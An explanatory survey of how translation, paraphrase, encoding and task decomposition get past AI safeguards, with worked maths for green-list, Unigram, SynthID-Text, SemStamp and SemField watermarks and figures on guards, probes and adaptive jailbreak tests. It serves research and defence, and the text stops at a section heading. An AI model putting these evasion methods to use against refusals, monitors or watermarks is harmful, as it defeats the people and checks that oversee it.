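# Transformation attacks on AI safeguards, and the defences that track meaning

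## What is laundering through transformation?

Laundering through transformation is a way of getting past an AI system's safeguards by changing the form of a text while keeping what makes it useful. A safeguard is any mechanism that detects, blocks or traces unwanted use of an AI system or its outputs. Safeguards include the training that makes a chatbot refuse some requests, the filters that companies place around the model, the hidden statistical marks that identify its writing, and the tests an author might use to show that a developer trained a model on their books. Many of these mechanisms respond to surface form, which is the particular words, characters, language or layout of a text. Surface form is easy to change, and a language model can do it in seconds.

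A forum for readers of detective novels might run a filter that hides any post containing the sentence "The butler did it". If a member posts the same sentence in French, the filter leaves it up, and the post spoils the ending for everyone who reads French. Filters built on language models are far less crude, but some share this weakness. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards, which are models that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. For 1,220 proposed actions with known labels, they translated the user's instruction into five languages and changed nothing else. The most sensitive guard changed 12% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili. Guards built on frontier models shifted by at most about one percentage point.

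### The pattern

Write *D* for the safeguard and *x* for an item it judges, which may be a request, an answer, an essay or a dataset. *D*(*x*) is 1 if the safeguard flags the item and 0 if it lets the item through. Usually *D* rests on a score and a threshold, so that it flags every item whose score reaches the cut-off. The attacker has a set of transformations, and some of them keep what the attacker needs. The safeguard holds only if, for every such transformation *T*,

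*D*(*T*(*x*)) = *D*(*x*).

This property is called invariance, meaning that the verdict is the same before and after the change. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) similarly represents a jailbreak as a map from a base prompt to a new prompt. Sending the base prompt unaltered is the special case in which the map changes nothing.

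Most of the difficulty is that a safeguard has to work on every form of a request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025, each in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. No single form was the most dangerous for all the models, and most of the significant effects of any one form were protective. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests that a model handled safely in the standard wording drew an unsafe answer in at least one other form. Chance does not explain this, since no new failures appeared when the researchers sent the standard wording five times to two of the models at minimum output randomness. An attacker needs only one form that works, and which one works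 varies from request to request.

Invariance alone doesn't show that a safeguard works, since a filter that blocks everything is perfectly invariant. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the agent guards, gave identical verdicts in every language, but it also gave identical verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the user's request. Its stability under translation therefore isn't evidence of how well it understands requests in Swahili. The equation matters only for a safeguard that judges the original items correctly and can still distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones that resemble them.

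### What the attacker keeps

The attacker may need the meaning of a text, its quality for some purpose, or a capability. A defence suited to one of these cases may be useless in another.

Translation, paraphrase and encoding aim to keep meaning, but whether they do has to be tested. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) uses only rule-based changes that a reverse rule can undo exactly. This guarantees that no information is lost, but the paper still treats the preservation of meaning as something to check by experiment. A defender may be able to recover the meaning when an attacker uses transformations that aim to keep it. One way is canonicalisation, which converts the input to a standard form, for example by decoding or translating it, before judging it.

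A student who hands in a machine-written essay needs the grade, so any essay that earns the same grade will do, even one with a different thesis and different examples. A safeguard that tracks the meaning of the original essay will not recognise such a replacement. One of the impossibility proofs about watermarks starts from this freedom to change the meaning. The attacker must still preserve quality, because a text that escapes detection but reads badly is of no use. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, therefore count a watermark as successfully removed only if the new text also passes an automatic quality check. In one of their settings, an attack that rewrites only suspicious-looking spans removed the mark from 89% of the texts that carried it, but only 44% of all its outputs were both free of the mark and good enough. For a plain rewrite by a language model, the figures were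 82% and 78%. The quality ratings came from a model, with no human raters, so the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the exact figures.

An attacker can launder a capability by splitting a task into requests *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, each of which looks permissible, and combining the answers afterwards. No single text contains the capability, so a safeguard that judges requests one at a time may return 0 for each of them and be correct each time, based on that request alone. Understanding single texts better does not help, because the defender needs a verdict on the whole collection, and therefore a way to tell which requests belong together.

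### Four cases

The best-studied case is paraphrasing text to remove a watermark, a statistical signal in a model's output that lets the holder of a secret key identify the text. Many early schemes place the signal in the choice of words. The green-list watermark, for example, makes a secretly selected part of the vocabulary more frequent. In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) had a second language model rewrite whole passages from a small Llama model. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text recognised 99.8% of the green-list passages before the rewrite and 4.6% after it. Detection fell less, from 99.0% to 66.4%, for one version of their own semantic watermark, which ties the signal to the meaning of sentences.

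Translation and encoding can both get requests past refusals and filters. Early results concerned languages with little training data. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 attack that got past GPT-4's refusals about 79% of the time by translating requests into such languages. Later results are more mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages and found that 22 of 61 model configurations, including all 16 configurations of Grok, were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Changing the language still affects whether a safeguard works, but the direction of the effect varies between models. Artificial encodings can have a larger effect, and Li, Sovrano and colleagues report models that keep most of their skill on encoded text but lose much of their caution.

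Decomposition is an attack on refusals that splits a task into parts. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by mechanism, and includes requests broken into fragments that the model is later told to recombine. It also presents 1,364 adversarial conversations, mostly in Italian and averaging about three adversarial prompts each, and notes that the intent often becomes explicit only late in the conversation. Each of these attacks takes place within one conversation, so a good enough filter could in principle detect how the parts fit together. An attacker can prevent this by combining the answers offline or spreading the requests over several accounts.

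In the remaining case, a model developer does the laundering and a data owner tries to detect it. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) describes a developer who turns proprietary texts into surrogates with the same meaning, trains on the surrogates, and can then claim never to have used the originals. The owner's usual tool is membership inference, which tests whether a model predicts a text unusually well, as it tends to with text it has memorised. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reports that such tests detect a signal on unmodified text but degrade sharply once the training data has been paraphrased.

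It is not always clear how well a rewrite keeps the original meaning. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) simulates an evasive trainer whose paraphrases share little wording with the source. It uses a score called MAUVE to support the claim that the paraphrases are faithful, but MAUVE compares whole collections of text, so it is weak evidence that any given sentence kept its meaning.

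Rewriting can also hide which model produced a text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) identified the model behind passages about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy. Paraphrasing the passages reduced accuracy to 53.1%, and changing their style reduced it to 29.0%. Accuracy at telling machine text from human text stayed close to perfect throughout.

### What a defence can read

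The simplest defences check characters and words. Blocklists work this way, and so do green-list detectors, which count favoured words. They are fast and easy to audit, but any thorough rewording defeats them.

The next level down is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It is only a proxy for meaning. *SemStamp* (2023), an early semantic watermark, uses an encoder built on a network that others had trained to reproduce the similarity scores in a standard benchmark. Further training moves each sentence's embedding closer to that of a machine-made paraphrase than to that of a random sentence. The encoder's measure of similarity therefore depends on one benchmark's scores and on the kinds of paraphrase one paraphraser produces. A defence built on embeddings inherits their errors. In SemField, for instance, a sentence's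 score is the projection of its embedding onto a secret random direction, and across keys the scores of two sentences have a correlation equal to the inner product of their embeddings. If a paraphrase moves the embedding a long way, the score changes too, even if a human reader would consider the paraphrase faithful.

A defender can also use another model as a guard. The guard may judge the request alone, or it may be an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the request that produced it. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal numerical states instead of the text. The evidence so far is discouraging for probes, even though internal states might be expected to lie closer to meaning than words do. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness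 with the intent held fixed. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered 12 of them in the blunt wording and 340 in the indirect one. Four text guards, with thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, caught between 4% and 55% of those 340. Two probes and a similar method that also reads activations caught between 21% and 24%. The model's internal signal of harm weakened as the wording softened, and a probe trained on that signal weakens with it.

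Defences can also use information outside the text being judged. A stateful monitor judges each request in light of earlier ones, which is the obvious response to decomposition. A provider can store its past outputs and search them for a match to a suspect text, which requires no signal in the text itself. Both methods give the defence more information, but it may be just as superficial. The monitor might only scan the requests for keywords, and the search still needs a measure of similarity, usually word overlap or embeddings.

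### How researchers measure robustness

Detectors are measured mainly by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of target items that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both, so a true positive rate is only informative when the false positive rate is also given. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for reporting results at a very low false positive rate, 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier methods did poorly by that standard.

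Averages over all thresholds can make a detector look better than it is. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a random target item scores higher than a random innocent one. In one test by Gumma and colleagues, a watermark detector had an AUROC of 97.9% after a full rewrite, but it missed 24% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate.

Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. Suppose one text in a thousand carries a watermark and the detector catches 90% of those. Among 100,000 texts, it finds 90 of the 100 watermarked ones and wrongly flags 999 others, so only about one flag in twelve is right. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) makes the same objection to tests of whether a text was used to train a model, because the texts used are usually a small share of those that might have been.

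For refusals and filters, researchers mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what the safeguard was meant to deny. This figure can mislead because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, studies usually count goals reached and differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. This probability is 98% when *p* is 1% and *K* is 392, the number of tries used in one well-known study. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly variable, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of the prompts. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had reported a success rate of 88% for the best one on that model, though with a different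 judge.

Judge errors also distort the measured success rate. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. Two systems with a true rate of 50% can therefore have measured rates of 60% and 46%, even when the judge is 80% accurate on both.

Evaluations differ most in whether the attacker may adapt. In a fixed test, researchers run attacks written beforehand. An adaptive attacker reads each response and revises the next attempt, and so learns where the defence fails, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material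 that a model processes. The attacks came from automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

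These results show that the defences can be broken, but we can learn little from them about how much computing power an attack needs, because the researchers deliberately gave themselves plenty. A defence that survives an adaptive test may still fail against a better attacker. Even so, an adaptive test is much closer to the definition than a fixed one. A fixed test checks the equation *D*(*T*(*x*)) = *D*(*x*) for a handful of transformations chosen in advance, while an adaptive attacker searches for one that breaks it. Much of the evidence on transformations comes from fixed tests. The paraphrasers that attacked SemField had no access to the detector, and the translated instructions and the five forms of each harmful request were all written before any model was tested on them. The robustness figures from such experiments are best read as upper limits, because an attacker who could choose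 among the same transformations and try others would do at least as well.

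## Why does paraphrase remove watermarks carried by word choice?

Watermarks carried by word choice place their signal in particular words, and often in which words appear next to each other. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the words and their neighbours. In Gumma and colleagues' test, a single rewrite hid the green-list watermark in almost every passage. The arithmetic of the scheme explains how this can happen and why the watermark did much better in some earlier tests.

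### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, intervene at the moment when a language model picks its next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The watermark alters the scores just before the draw:

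1. The program computes a hash of the preceding token. A hash is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input. In the private version of the scheme, a secret key also goes into the hash.
2. The hash seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share *g* of the tokens, and a red list containing the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
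4. It draws the next token from the new probabilities, then starts again with a new split.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the likelihood of each green token relative to a red one by about 7.4. This strongly affects the choice of word where several would do. But where one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the bonus changes almost nothing, so the text stays sensible but that position carries hardly any signal. This makes computer code and memorised quotations hard to watermark.

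Anyone who holds the key can rebuild every split from the text alone, without running the model. The detector counts the green tokens, *G*, among the *T* tokens of the text. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green about *gT* times, and the detector measures how many standard deviations the real count lies above that:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*T* *g*(1 − *g*)).

At a threshold of 4, the false positive rate is about three in 100,000. The calculation treats each position as an independent draw, which is wrong for repeated phrases, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. They tested passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with *g* = 0.5 and δ = 2. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and 98.4% of the passages scored above the threshold.

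### What a rewrite does to the score

A passage with a somewhat weaker mark, again with *g* = 0.5, might have 140 green tokens out of 200, or 70%. Chance alone would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so *z* is 5.66 and the detector flags the passage.

Suppose someone paraphrases the passage at the same length. A position keeps its signal only if its token and the token before it both survive, still side by side. If the preceding token changes, the hash changes and the vocabulary splits differently, so the original token is green only half the time. If the paraphrase leaves the signal in 30% of positions, the green rate falls to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 56%, the count to 112, and *z* to 1.70, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1.70 would catch about half of such paraphrases but would also wrongly flag more than 4% of all unmarked texts.

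A paraphraser can disrupt the watermark without replacing most of the words. If each token survives with a probability of 55%, independently of the others, a pair of neighbours survives only about 30% of the time. Hashing more than one preceding token makes the watermark easier to disrupt. As Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain, with a window of five tokens, a single change scrambles the lists for the next five positions. They recommend a window of two or three for the simple version of the scheme. A longer window helps keep the lists secret. When only one token goes into the hash, an observer with enough text can work out the lists by counting which words follow a given word unusually often.

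Light editing weakens the watermark much less than paraphrase does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a strict version in which the model never uses a red token. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way, the score is still about 6.3.

### When length brings the signal back

Even after the paraphrase in the example, 56% of the tokens are green, which is more than expected by chance. The expected score grows with the square root of the text's length, so it will reach any threshold if the text is long enough. Here the average score reaches 4 at about 1,100 tokens. The detector would still miss about half of the texts of that length, because about half score below the average. Catching 98% of them would take about 2,500 tokens. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the surplus of green tokens, so if a paraphraser halves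 the surplus, the detector needs four times as much text.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* by having GPT-3.5 and Dipper, a paraphrasing model, rewrite watermarked passages from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The detector's AUROC was above 99.9% before the rewrite. Afterwards it stayed above 85% for passages of about 200 tokens and above 90% for passages that had started at 600. The researchers also recruited 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand, with gift certificates for the best. The students weakened the watermark more than either model did, but at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector still recognised their paraphrases after about 800 tokens on average. Some of the original token sequences usually survive because paraphrasers tend to reuse phrases and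 long words often consist of several tokens.

This is good evidence that a paraphrase in 2023 weakened the watermark without erasing it. It is less reassuring about ordinary use, because 800 tokens is roughly 600 English words, more than most emails, product reviews or forum posts contain. GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise long passages, sometimes cutting them by more than half, which reduces the evidence further. The surplus that survives depends on the paraphraser. The formula gives the length needed for a given surplus, but it doesn't limit how small a surplus a better paraphraser might leave.

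### A fixed list and a tournament

The obvious repair is to stop hashing the neighbours. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme called Unigram, which splits the vocabulary once and uses the same green list at every position. A surviving token therefore keeps its colour whatever stands next to it. If 55% of the tokens survive in the worked example and the replacements are green half the time, the green rate is 61% instead of 56%. The score is 3.11, still below the detection threshold of 4, but detection would need only about 330 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the original scheme.

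Zhao and colleagues also prove that if an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces η tokens in a text of *T* tokens, then for moderate η the score falls by at most (1 + *g*/2)η/√*T*. For the 200-token passage with a score of 5.66, this means that no set of 18 edits can bring the score below 4. A paraphrase usually makes far more than 18 edits, so the theorem does not cover it, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is a poor measure of how much effort a paraphrase takes. They also tested paraphrase experimentally. After ChatGPT had rewritten continuations of Wikipedia articles, the detector recognised 86.6% of the Unigram texts and 56.5% of those with the original green-list mark, at a false positive rate of 1%. For answers to questions from Reddit, the figures were 44.2% and 32.7%.

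The fixed list is harder to keep secret, because an observer needs less text to learn one list than to learn thousands. Someone who knows the list can avoid the green words, or use them heavily to make a human text look machine-written. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the list from time to time.

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, instead chooses words by tournament sampling, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. A hash of the key and the last few tokens, four in their experiments, seeds a set of functions that each give every token a score of 0 or 1. With three such functions, the program draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the token with the higher score on the first function wins, with ties broken at random. The program then compares the four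 winners in pairs on the second function and the remaining two on the third, and the final winner becomes the next token. The experiments generally used 30 rounds.

In a one-round tournament between two different tokens, at least one has a score of 1 three times out of four, so the winner scores 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for an unmarked token. The detector measures this difference by averaging the scores over the whole text. If both candidates are the same token, the tournament doesn't affect the choice, so predictable text carries little signal here too.

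This design is attractive because it has little effect on quality. With two competitors in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random seeds. Dathathri and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers in a live experiment covering about 20 million responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by at most 0.02 percentage points. They did not design the watermark to resist paraphrase, and they say that rewriting by a language model weakens it. A position keeps its full signal only if the token and the four before it all survive in order. If each token independently has a 55% chance of surviving, this happens about 5% of the time. Real paraphrases keep some phrases whole, so the true share should be higher.

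### Comparing the schemes under attack

*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WaterPark, a common platform for testing ten watermarks against 12 attacks. For the main results, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, wrote conclusions to academic papers. The table gives the share of watermarked texts that each detector recognised at a 1% false positive rate. The percentage beside Dipper is the share of the text it was set to reword.

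| Watermark | No attack | Synonyms | Dipper, 20% | Dipper, 40% | Into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.3% | 88.7% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 91.9% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |

The results fit this mechanism. Replacing a few words with synonyms does little harm to any of the three watermarks. Translating the text into French and back changes both the words and their order, and detectors then miss most of the texts watermarked by the two schemes that hash neighbouring tokens, but few of those watermarked by Unigram.

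A stronger paraphraser removes this advantage. Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase 100 successfully detected texts for each watermark, keeping them at a similar length. After one pass, every detector recognised fewer than 30% of its texts. After a few more passes, the rate was below 15% even for Unigram. A fixed list preserves the signal when a paraphrase reorders the words, but not when it replaces them. These rates are much lower than the 86.6% that Zhao and colleagues reported for Unigram after a ChatGPT rewrite. The two experiments differ in the generating model, the kind of text and the wording of the instruction, so no single number describes how well a watermark survives paraphrasing by ChatGPT.

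Liang and colleagues regard such a capable paraphraser as mostly outside their threat model, because someone with access to one could use it to write the text in the first place. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made the same argument when they introduced the green list. The argument is unconvincing because rewording a text can be easier than writing it. For example, a student may need a strong model to solve a problem set but only a weak one to reword the solution.

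Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, used a weak paraphraser, Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. It rewrote texts with green-list and Unigram watermarks that the same model had produced, and texts with a SynthID-Text watermark from the larger Gemma-2-9b-it. For each watermark, they generated 30 texts from 15 prompts and tried up to 450 paraphrases. Across all three watermarks, they kept 846 paraphrases whose embeddings stayed close to the original's, whose wording had changed enough and whose length was similar. Where the detector had recognised the original, paraphrasing removed the green-list watermark in 100 of 100 cases, Unigram in 41 of 41 and SynthID-Text in 58 of 59.

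These results are weaker than they look because the detectors had already missed most of the texts before any attack (70% for the green list, 83% for Unigram and 80% for SynthID-Text). The 100 successful removals for the green list come from only nine originals, those for Unigram from five, and those for SynthID-Text from six. The formula predicts a high miss rate because the texts were only 50 tokens long. With half the vocabulary green, a text of that length needs 40 green tokens to reach a score of 4, and OPT-1.3B's average rate of about 80% would only just produce that many. The study shows that a small model can erase the weak evidence in short marked texts, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to an essay.

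Tamim and Khan examined whether watermark evidence could stand up in court. US federal courts assess scientific evidence by the Daubert criteria, one of which concerns the known or potential error rate. They judged that all three watermarks failed that criterion. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 unmarked control texts, including a standard sentence from typing tests, and moving its threshold by 10% reversed 93.6% of its verdicts. Tamim and Khan tested an open-source copy, so these faults may not exist in Google's own system. WaterPark supports their broader concern about error rates. After the same attack, Liang and colleagues' detector recognised 85.8% of green-list texts from one model and 33.4% from another. An expert witness who didn't know which model had produced a text could not say how likely the detector was to miss it.

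Tamim and Khan found no false positives among 237 control texts for the green list and Unigram watermarks. A high score is therefore still fairly strong evidence that a text carries the mark, at least if nobody has forged it. A low score is weak evidence of human authorship, because a paraphrased machine text can score just as low.

Some researchers are trying to make word-level marks sturdier with error-correcting codes, which spread a message over many positions so that a decoder can recover it even when some are wrong. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *CORE-BREW*, use such a code to embed a longer message, like a user identifier. Their detector gives less weight to positions where the model had little choice of word. They report that it generally detects the mark better after edits and paraphrases than an earlier version of their scheme did, but the marked text is less fluent by one automatic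 measure, and the full detector needs access to the model. A code can repair only a limited share of errors, and a rewrite that replaces most of the words leaves little of the signal to decode. Semantic watermarks depend less on particular words because they put the signal in the meaning of whole sentences.

### Detectors that look for machine style

A detector can also look for the habits of machine writing instead of a planted signal, so it can work on text from models whose developers never marked it. DetectGPT uses the fact that a model usually gives its own sentences a higher probability than slightly altered versions of them. RADAR is a classifier trained adversarially to withstand paraphrase. In their follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran both detectors on the rewritten passages. DetectGPT did badly throughout, while RADAR did reasonably well against both machine paraphrasers.

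A rewrite by another model replaces the exact sentences that DetectGPT relies on, but the result is still machine writing, so a classifier that has learned the general style may recognise it. Armstrong's results are consistent with this, since paraphrasing disguised which model had written a passage but not that a machine had written it. However, those passages were all about financial risk, and a classifier that works this well on them may do much worse on other subjects.

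The main weakness of style detectors is their false positive rate, which depends on how a person writes. A watermark's false positive rate follows from the random split of the vocabulary, so the key holder can calculate it in advance for almost any writer. Dathathri and colleagues note that style detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and that the differences these detectors rely on may shrink as models improve. Zhao and colleagues ran their Unigram watermark detector on essays people wrote for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the scores were far below the threshold.

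Liang and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by training a classifier to recognise watermarked text without the key. It caught at least 97% of the texts at a false positive rate of 1%. After a Dipper paraphrase, fewer than 7% of the texts escaped both the classifier and the watermark's own detector, whichever watermark was used. The training set weakens this result because the marked examples came from OPT-1.3B and the unmarked ones from ChatGPT, which stood in for human writers. The classifier may have learned to distinguish the two models instead. An attacker can also practise on such a classifier. When Liang and colleagues altered texts step by step to get past it, most of the watermark detectors recognised fewer than 10% of them.

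### Marking duties and current practice

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable format. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the requirement applies from 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that day on, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones. The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council adopted on 29 June 2026. It is the only extension the package grants under Article 50, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*.

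Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions metadata, which is information stored alongside the content, as an alternative to a watermark. Metadata is an even weaker mark for text, since it disappears when someone copies the words into another document. Tamim and Khan quote the EU's standard, which is that marks should be "sufficiently reliable" and robust as far as technically feasible. A provider could use that qualification to argue that no available method survives a determined rewrite.

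California's SB 942 sounds stricter, but its disclosure duties cover images, video and audio, not text, so weak text watermarks do not put a provider in breach of it. Tamim and Khan nevertheless quote its demand for disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and treat the statute as a mandate that text watermarks fail to meet.

Google is the clearest example of a provider that says it watermarks text. Dathathri and colleagues reported in October 2024 that SynthID-Text was watermarking responses in Gemini and Gemini Advanced. Liu, Chen and colleagues write in *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) that most providers do not publicly disclose any use of watermarks.

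Outsiders have therefore begun to add their own marks by giving chatbots instructions. A conference can hide an instruction in a submitted paper so that a chatbot asked to review the paper will favour certain words. The machine learning conference ICML used a similar method in 2026 and identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, as machine-written. A reviewer could remove this kind of mark too by rewording the chatbot's answer. The method also depends on the chatbot following the instruction without spoiling its prose. Liu and colleagues tested 14 models on three kinds of instruction, and none produced both a detectable mark and good text on all three. Gemini 3 Pro followed an instruction to favour words starting with certain letters so thoroughly that detection was perfect, but the perplexity of its text, a measure of how unnatural the wording is, rose from 4.33 to 67.61.

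If more providers watermarked their text, paraphrasing would less often leave text unmarked. Someone who rewrites a marked essay with a chatbot that adds its own watermark replaces one mark with another, so they need a paraphraser that adds none. Dathathri and colleagues concede that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which people can run themselves. Tamim and Khan used an open model as their paraphraser and ran it on the free tier of a cloud service.

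## Do watermarks and records tied to meaning survive rewriting?

Semantic watermarks survive rewriting more often than marks carried by single words, as Gumma and colleagues found with their SemField scheme. They still fail in many cases. Searching a provider's past outputs gives the defender more to compare, but it requires a large and sensitive record of them.

### From permitted words to permitted sentences

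SemStamp, from 2023, applies the idea of the green list to whole sentences. Random planes, fixed by a secret key, divide the embedding space into regions. Three planes, for example, make eight regions. A hash of the previous sentence's region determines which regions are permitted for the next sentence. The model writes a sentence, and the program checks where its embedding falls. If the region is forbidden, the model writes another, until one lands in a permitted region or the program reaches its limit on attempts. The detector counts the sentences in permitted regions, as a green-list detector counts green tokens.

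A faithful paraphrase usually has an embedding close to the original's, so it tends to stay in the same region. However, the method slows generation. If a quarter of the regions are permitted and the model's sentences are spread evenly across all regions, each sentence takes four attempts on average. The slowdown was greater in practice, and *DENMARK* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a factor of 20.9.

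SemStamp also depends on the order and boundaries of sentences. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 texts and found that the number of sentences changed in most of them. When a paraphraser splits a sentence in two, the next sentence has a new predecessor and can lose its mark even if its own wording hasn't changed. On passages from a collection of books, SemStamp's detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 91% to 22% after a GPT-3.5 paraphrase.

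AliMark, their own scheme, gives each sentence a mark that doesn't depend on its neighbours. The key determines a long string of secret bits, eight for each sentence position, and eight secret directions in the embedding space. A sentence's embedding yields one bit per direction, depending on which side of it the embedding lies. The program picks one of 64 candidate sentences whose bits best match the secret bits for that position. The detector then aligns the bits of the suspect text with the secret string, allowing for missing and extra sentences. It also tries joining each pair of neighbouring sentences and cutting each sentence in half, to undo any splits or merges the paraphraser made. After a GPT-3.5 paraphrase, AliMark's detector caught 29% to 60% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, depending on the model and the dataset, while SemStamp's caught 6% to 17%. AliMark's detector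 can only partly undo splits and merges, because it tries one join or cut at a time and a thorough rewrite may contain several.

### SemField

SemField avoids the alignment problem by adding the sentences together. The secret key generates a direction *w*, a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, with one number for each number in an embedding. The program scales every sentence's embedding to length 1 and adds the embeddings up to get *A*. The document's score is

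*Z* = (*w* · *A*) / |*A*|,

where *w* · *A* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |*A*| is the length of *A*. The score is high when the text as a whole points in roughly the same direction as the key.

To write a marked text, the model produces 64 candidates for each new sentence. The program calculates *Z* with each candidate added and keeps the one that gives the highest value.

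Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let *w* be (1, 2), and suppose the first sentence has the embedding (1, 0), so that *Z* is 1. The model offers three candidates for the second sentence:

| Candidate | Its own score | *A* with it added | Document score *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.32 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 |
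| (0, 1) | 2.0 | (1, 1) | 2.12 |

The program keeps (0, 1). The candidate (0.6, 0.8) scores higher on its own, but (0, 1) turns the whole document further towards *w*.

Swapping the two sentences gives (0, 1) + (1, 0), which is still (1, 1), so *Z* stays at 2.12. The same holds for any number of intact sentences, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A sentence repeated ten times also has the same *Z* as the sentence alone, because *w* · *A* and |*A*| both become ten times larger.

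If a paraphrase moves the second sentence's embedding from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), the score falls to 1.79. In SemStamp, a shift like this could push the sentence across a boundary and remove its whole contribution. In SemField, a small shift lowers the score only slightly. The same tolerance may let a mark survive an edit that reverses the text's meaning.

For a fixed text and a randomly drawn key, *Z* follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. The formula doesn't guarantee that rate when one key is used to judge many texts, as a real provider would do. On Gumma and colleagues' human-written texts, a 1% false positive rate required a threshold of about 2.56, so a provider should set the threshold by measurement.

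They also tested a variant called SemField-PL, in which the first sentence determines whether the document will lean towards *w* or away from it. The detector accepts a strong lean in either direction. This gives the program more freedom at the start but requires a higher threshold, about 2.8 for a false positive rate of 1%.

### How SemField performed

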